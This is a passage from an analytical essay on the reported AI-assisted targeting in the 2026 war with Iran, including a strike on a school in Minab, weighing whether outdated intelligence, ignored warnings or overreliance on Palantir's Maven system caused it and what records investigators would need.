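The same kinds of mistake that strand a convoy through a wrong truck count can kill people when reports feed into targeting. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

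Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

If the press accounts are right, the causes they name would need different remedies. Outdated intelligence is the same problem as last year's maintenance file, and whoever approves a target needs to see the date of the newest evidence behind it. To keep warnings from being ignored, someone would have to answer each one before the strike and have the power to delay the strike until then. Adding more alarms would not help.

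It is harder to judge from outside whether people relied too much on AI. The total of a thousand targets in 24 hours does not show how long anyone looked at the school. It averages one target every 86 seconds, which sounds too fast for careful review, but many teams can work at once, and people may have studied some targets for months.

To settle this, investigators would need the full record for that target, including which sources the staff used, how old those sources were, who received a warning and who approved the strike. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the case can't show whether an AI system lost the crucial information, people overlooked it, or both.
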